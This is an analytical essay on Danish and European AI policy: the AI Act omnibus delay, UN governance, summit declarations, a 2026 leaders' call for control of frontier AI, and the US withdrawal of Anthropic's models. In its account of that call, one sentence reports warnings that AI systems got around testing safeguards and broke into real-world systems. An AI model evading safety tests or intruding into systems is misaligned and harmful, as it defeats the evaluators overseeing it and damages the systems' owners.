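It also argued that Europe needs a strong industry to keep its lead in setting global rules. This is more doubtful. The EU passed the GDPR and the AI Act without having a company comparable to Google, and foreign companies comply because they want to sell to some 450 million people. The argument is stronger for enforcement than for lawmaking, since the Commission will hesitate to ban a model if European hospitals and companies have nothing to replace it with.

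Denmark's position can be read as having moved from caution to competitiveness. The ambassador wanted to slow down in 2023, and a year later her ministry wanted to "accelerate and empower" European technology firms. The strategy contains no request to slow AI adoption.

On the other reading, the ministry added an aim but still thought, as Meldgaard had in 2023, that politicians must set the rules. In the interview, she had praised the technology's opportunities and insisted that she was no Luddite. She had also tied her request for caution to the absence of a law, so once lawmakers had agreed on one, she could drop the request without changing her mind.

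The second reading fits better on who should set the limits, since nothing changed there. The emphasis did change on the pace of adoption, and the ministry didn't explain why. If caution was appropriate until the rules were in place, it should have lasted until they applied, and in May 2024 the rules for high-risk uses would not apply for more than two years.

Much also depends on what the ministry meant by burdens. It didn't say which rules it wanted to lighten, and it didn't name the AI Act as one of them. Letting a start-up report the same facts once, instead of to three authorities, would save it money without making anyone less safe. Letting it skip a test for discrimination would also save money, but would remove a protection for the people it assesses.

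### The Danish presidency and the AI omnibus

Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, from July to December 2025. At the start of its term, *Denmark and the EU in the global tech race* (2025), a fact sheet from the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, warned that the EU was falling behind and called for a "willingness to take risks". The ministry was more positive about Denmark, where 78% of investment in research and development went to high-tech sectors. But pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies accounted for much of that, so the figure is weak evidence about Danish AI. The fact sheet does not discuss the AI Act, and it came from the business ministry rather than the foreign ministry or its tech ambassador.

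The Commission proposed simplifying the Act on 19 November 2025, and its proposal, *digital omnibus om kunstig intelligens* (2025), reached the Council the next day. Denmark had about six weeks left as chair of the Council. The chair is supposed to broker a compromise, so Denmark's role is poor evidence of what it wanted. Judging by the 2024 strategy, Denmark probably supported simplification in general, but supporting lighter paperwork doesn't mean supporting a delay to the rules on high-risk uses.

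In *EU's digitale omnibus om kunstig intelligens (AI-omnibus)*, DI Digital, the digital branch of the Confederation of Danish Industry, was positive about the omnibus, with a number of reservations. It welcomed the willingness to adjust rules that hold back innovation and described the aim as simplifying the AI Act without changing its basic level of protection.

The European Parliament voted on the package at its session of 15–18 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Resultat af Europa-Parlamentets førstebehandling* (2026). Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026) reported to Danish readers that the Parliament had postponed important dates after pressure. The rules for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The duties of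 model providers stayed in force. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) had reported it would.

The delay affects the uses that worried Meldgaard. The Act's high-risk rules won't protect people applying for benefits until more than four and a half years after her interview. Until then, they have some protection under the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. There was also a reasonable practical case for the delay, because at least one member state, Denmark, hadn't appointed its supervisors.

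The delay is a rather blunt way to make Europe more competitive, because it helps an American company that sells recruitment software in Copenhagen just as it helps a Danish one. But small firms gain relatively more, since fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on them, and many European AI companies are small.

### The 2026 government programme

The four-party government that took office in June 2026 gave AI its own chapter in its programme, *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen*, published by the Prime Minister's Office. Kasper Lynge Jacobsen, an AI analyst at the business association Dansk Erhverv, says in Computerworld's *Regeringsgrundlaget er ambitiøst på AI* (2026) that no Danish government had done so before.

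The government promised to balance AI's great potential against its great risks. It wanted clear and predictable rules for business, and it wanted Denmark to take an active part in the debate on global AI regulation. Denmark would lead the EU towards tougher regulation of the tech giants, with a ban on addictive design, a common age limit for social media and higher taxes. In the chapter on Europe, the government also promised to remove rules and burdens that hinder new technology. These aims can coexist if the tougher rules fall on the largest platforms and the relief goes to everyone else. Neither chapter mentions the tech ambassador, and the government didn't say whether it wanted further changes to the AI Act.

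The government's boldest plans were for its own use of AI. It planned a fund to speed up the use of AI in the public sector, a general legal basis in data protection law for authorities that use AI, and digital assistants across the welfare system. It expected AI to free at least 30,000 full-time staff years for other tasks. Jacobsen approved of the ambition but thought several of the proposals were too soft to achieve it.

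Christina Egelund, the digital minister, took the same position in August. The public sector had been thorough and perhaps cautious, she said in Computerworld's *Digitaliseringsminister Christina Egelunds AI-visioner for Danmark* (2026), "but now we must get going". The government now wanted to move fastest in welfare, an area where the tech ambassador had advised going slowly in 2023.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a welfare system includes a lot of logistical work like that done in warehouses. At the event where Egelund spoke, the head of the IT company KMD praised Lemvig, a municipality in western Jutland, for freeing up staff by letting AI plan their driving routes. A bad route wastes half an hour but isn't unjust to anyone. Meldgaard's division works better if it separates tasks rather than sectors, and on that basis she could have supported much of the programme. But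 the government didn't make that distinction in its AI chapter. It promised ethical and responsible use without mentioning explanation or human review, which are both necessary when AI recommends whether to grant a disability pension, though not when it plans routes.

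## International governance: the UN, allies and dependence on foreign AI

The EU can enforce the AI Act against any company that sells AI in Europe, but it can't use the Act to stop a laboratory in California from building a dangerous model, or to make a foreign government let Europeans use a good one. Denmark needs agreements with other countries for both. Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls its aim "responsible governance", which its *Current priorities* defines in one line as "shaping global norms" for the technologies of the coming decade. That definition is vague, but Denmark has been a little more specific elsewhere.

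### What Denmark asks for

In 2023 governments were discussing the Global Digital Compact, the United Nations agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted the following year. The adviser Sara Rendtorff-Smith gave Denmark's statement on AI, which Denmark's Mission to the UN published. She admitted that governments still had a limited understanding of generative AI, and asked for a legal framework that would protect human rights and suit future technology as well as ChatGPT. She said Denmark would also keep proposing "checks and balances" to the companies, but that the global community would define them.

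In the AI chapter of its 2024 strategy, Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted countries and companies to cooperate on norms, rules and standards. It also wanted incentives to use AI on global problems, more influence for the EU, and more attention abroad to Denmark's use of AI in health, welfare, climate and democracy.

| | 2023 statement | 2024 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | A lasting legal framework, with duties for developers and users | Shared norms, rules and standards |
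| Misuse | Protection from "harmful use", without examples | Cybersecurity and AI-generated disinformation |
| Human rights | The main purpose of the legal framework | A priority in the ministry's UN work, but absent from the AI chapter |
| Inequality between countries | A hope that AI will support the UN's development goals | Wider access to technology, and AI for education, health and fighting poverty |
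| The most capable models | Nothing specific | An undefined reference to long-term systemic risks |

Denmark was clearest about human rights and vaguest about the most capable models. It didn't propose a test that models should pass before release, or an institution that could check on companies. This is understandable in the 2023 statement, a short speech in talks about general principles. It's harder to excuse in the strategy, which came out six months after governments had met in Britain to discuss the risks of these models. Vague requests are easier for other governments to accept, but they leave Denmark no way to tell whether those governments have done what it asked.

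The ministry also wanted the Compact to keep a "multi-stakeholder" approach, in which companies, researchers and civil society help govern technology alongside states. For the internet, this is a sensible defence against governments that would like to shut it down before an election. It suits frontier AI less well, because the companies helping to govern it would be the ones that governments want to restrain. Governments still have to consult these companies, because they know things about their models that no ministry knows. But the ministry didn't make clear whether it wanted companies only to be consulted or also to have a say in decisions.

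### Richer and poorer countries

About a week after the ministry presented the strategy, Meldgaard told Euronews that she had noticed "increasing tension" between the Global North and South. She said technology should help close that gap and that people should use it "not to hold anyone down, but to lift them up". She expected the Compact to become the "north star" for diplomats who work on technology.

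The two sides probably want different things from AI. The ministry's strategy includes results from a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 71% of respondents in India thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States and 31% in France. A government whose voters expect to gain from AI may see European caution as a way of keeping its country behind. It may also have little influence over how AI is governed. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued in *In the web* that rivalry between the United States and China leaves the Global South with "little to no say" in how the world governs technology. It wanted the EU to uphold the Compact and address those countries' needs.

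Denmark set aside 300 million kroner for 2023 to 2026 to help civil society groups in developing countries and crisis regions use technology, including AI, in their work for democracy and human rights. The ministry also planned to offer officials from partner countries short fellowships in Silicon Valley. Such help may benefit an activist in Nairobi a lot, but it doesn't give Kenya computing power or a say in how OpenAI designs its models.

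The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) had pointed to a different kind of inequality a few years earlier. DIIS urged the ministry to raise this with the UN organisations it already worked with, because they are among the largest collectors and users of data on vulnerable people. This was good advice, because a refugee who needs food can hardly refuse to hand over personal data, and Denmark has more leverage over an organisation it helps to fund than over Google. The ministry didn't take up the idea in the 2024 strategy.

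Governments agreed in the Compact to set up an independent scientific panel on AI. One of the panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Security Council in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Denmark negotiated on the Compact mostly through the EU, so its own influence on the result is hard to measure.

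### The EU, NATO and the network of tech ambassadors

Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the non-profit DiploFoundation, objected in the same Euronews article that "Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies" because that is the EU's responsibility. He made an exception for cybersecurity, where member states can make their own laws.

He is largely right, but the ministry mostly agrees. It wrote in the strategy that Denmark has the most influence when the EU takes part in a strong and coordinated way. The objection applies mainly to Denmark's talks with companies, and much less to its work with other governments.

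The EU's common digital diplomacy, which Denmark had pushed for, dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A shared EU position on AI was still only an aim in the 2024 strategy. The EU hadn't fully achieved it by September 2026, when the President of the European Commission signed an international appeal on frontier AI that France did not sign.

The most tangible result of Denmark's efforts in NATO is an accelerator programme in Denmark, which the ministry describes as a quantum programme. The ministry didn't report a comparable result on AI.

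Denmark and Australia run a yearly retreat for tech and cyber ambassadors. It probably saves everyone time, since a 2023 DiploFoundation study found that 63 countries already had some presence in Silicon Valley. The retreat has produced no known agreement on AI or promise from an AI company, but it may still be worth holding for the information the diplomats exchange.

Denmark ran the Tech for Democracy project from 2021 to 2023. Its partners produced the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy and more than ten "action coalitions", which worked on credible information online, harassment of women and election integrity. Most of this work preceded generative AI. The work on elections has become more useful now that anyone can fake a politician's voice, but the ministry listed no coalition devoted to AI.

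At the UN, Denmark often speaks jointly with its neighbours. Its ambassador, Christina Markus Lassen, spoke for eight Nordic and Baltic countries at an informal Security Council meeting that followed the Council's first session on AI, in July 2023. She warned that people could misuse AI in ways that pose great security risks (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, *Joint Nordic-Baltic statement at UNSC Arria-formula meeting on Artificial Intelligence*). In September 2025, Iceland's foreign minister spoke for Denmark and the other Nordic countries in a Council debate on AI (Permanent Mission of Iceland to the UN, *Joint Nordic Statement*, 2025). Joint statements give a small country some influence, but it has to settle for wording that its partners accept.

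### Summit declarations

Denmark didn't sign the declarations from the first two AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul the following May. At Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on AI safety, according to IAPP's *AI safety agreement draws global support*. The EU took part both times, so Denmark had some indirect representation.

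Denmark signed the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to the list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. China supported the statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign, DW (2025) reported, and Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation". The statement committed Denmark to very little, since few governments would openly oppose such broad aims.

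Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen signed something much more specific in September 2026. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
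- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

This covers most of what the 2024 strategy left out on frontier models. It also fits Meldgaard's concern about the Global South, because the leaders didn't want tighter control to widen the gap between countries. The ministry had named Kenya, Brazil and India as partners for its tech diplomacy, but of the three, only Kenya's president signed.

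The leaders' first request, that companies develop protocols that include mandatory testing, is weak because a company can drop a test it imposes on itself. Only a government can make the test binding, and the governments with the most power over frontier AI companies didn't take part. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders from 21 countries and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing. An institution without the United States and China couldn't verify much. Britain may still join some agreement, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global one during his country's G20 presidency.

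The day after the Dutch government published the call, the Security Council held its high-level meeting on AI. Denmark was an elected member of the Council for 2025 and 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the meeting that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He also supported common standards for measuring capabilities, so he and Frederiksen had now both publicly backed shared standards.

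Denmark was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results. The wording was apparently still changing that day. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it.

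Little can be read into Denmark's absence, since Germany, Spain and most other signatories of the September call were also missing and the list stayed open. Still, companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call, which is the combination Danish tech diplomacy is supposed to achieve, and two of Denmark's Nordic neighbours were among the signatories.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Frederiksen had endorsed much of this in September, so Denmark's agreement would commit her to little new except the deadline.

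### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models so far, on 9 June 2026. About 72 hours later the American government cited national security and used export controls to bar foreigners from using them. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models, according to Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026).

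Denmark's usual methods were no use here. Pressure from the ambassador would not have helped, because Anthropic already wanted foreign customers but had no lawful way to serve them. The AI Act didn't help either, because the Commission can use it to force a model off the European market but not to require that a model stay available.

The EU had to negotiate with Washington, and the two sides discussed a "trusted partner" arrangement that would give allies access to the most advanced American models. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had already raised the subject several times at the G7 summit in Évian. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the United States shouldn't "discriminate" against its partners and wanted to know what the security concerns were. The summit ended on 17 June with a promise of closer cooperation, according to B.T.'s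 *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), though the G7 has no formal powers. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to a later Lawfare analysis. It is unclear how much European pressure contributed to their return.

Denmark isn't a member of the G7, so Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, represented it at the summit. She argued that Europeans and Americans rely on each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both gain if people can safely use the best models. The Danish foreign ministry is not known to have responded publicly. It may have worked through the EU or its embassy in Washington, which would have been more suitable than the tech ambassador.

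The ministry had considered dependence before, but mostly dependence on companies. In its 2024 strategy, it gave the example of a private business owner who could decide whether Ukrainian soldiers had internet access at the front. It also warned that large tech companies might stop supporting Ukraine if tensions arose. In June 2026, however, Anthropic had as little choice as its customers. Samuelsen's old comparison of companies with countries omits that Anthropic still has to obey a state, even though it may affect Denmark more than most states do.

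Denmark also could not easily object to the American order on principle. Its ministry had supported keeping European technology away from competitors, and three months later its prime minister called for stricter control of frontier models. Denmark can still complain, without contradicting itself, that the US government acted alone, excluded people by nationality and didn't explain the danger to its allies. Virkkunen made roughly this complaint.

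A trusted partner arrangement would get Danish companies and hospitals their access back after another such order. But the US government would decide who counts as trusted, and could change its mind. Denmark has more reason than most allies to worry about that, because President Trump has repeatedly said he wants the United States to take over Greenland.

The ministry's longer-term answer is a stronger European industry, so that Europe acts as a player and "not merely as a playing field". Meldgaard told Euronews that start-ups move to the United States partly because Europe is still "27 different markets". Merging those markets will take years, and the ministry has published no known plan for what Denmark would do if Washington withdrew a model again in the meantime. Some Danish authorities are looking for alternatives themselves. The city of Aarhus is working with OS2, a public-sector open-source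 community, to give its staff generative AI without becoming more dependent on American companies, according to a sponsored item in Computerworld. A model that a city runs on its own servers can't be withdrawn within 72 hours, but it may be much less capable than Fable 5.
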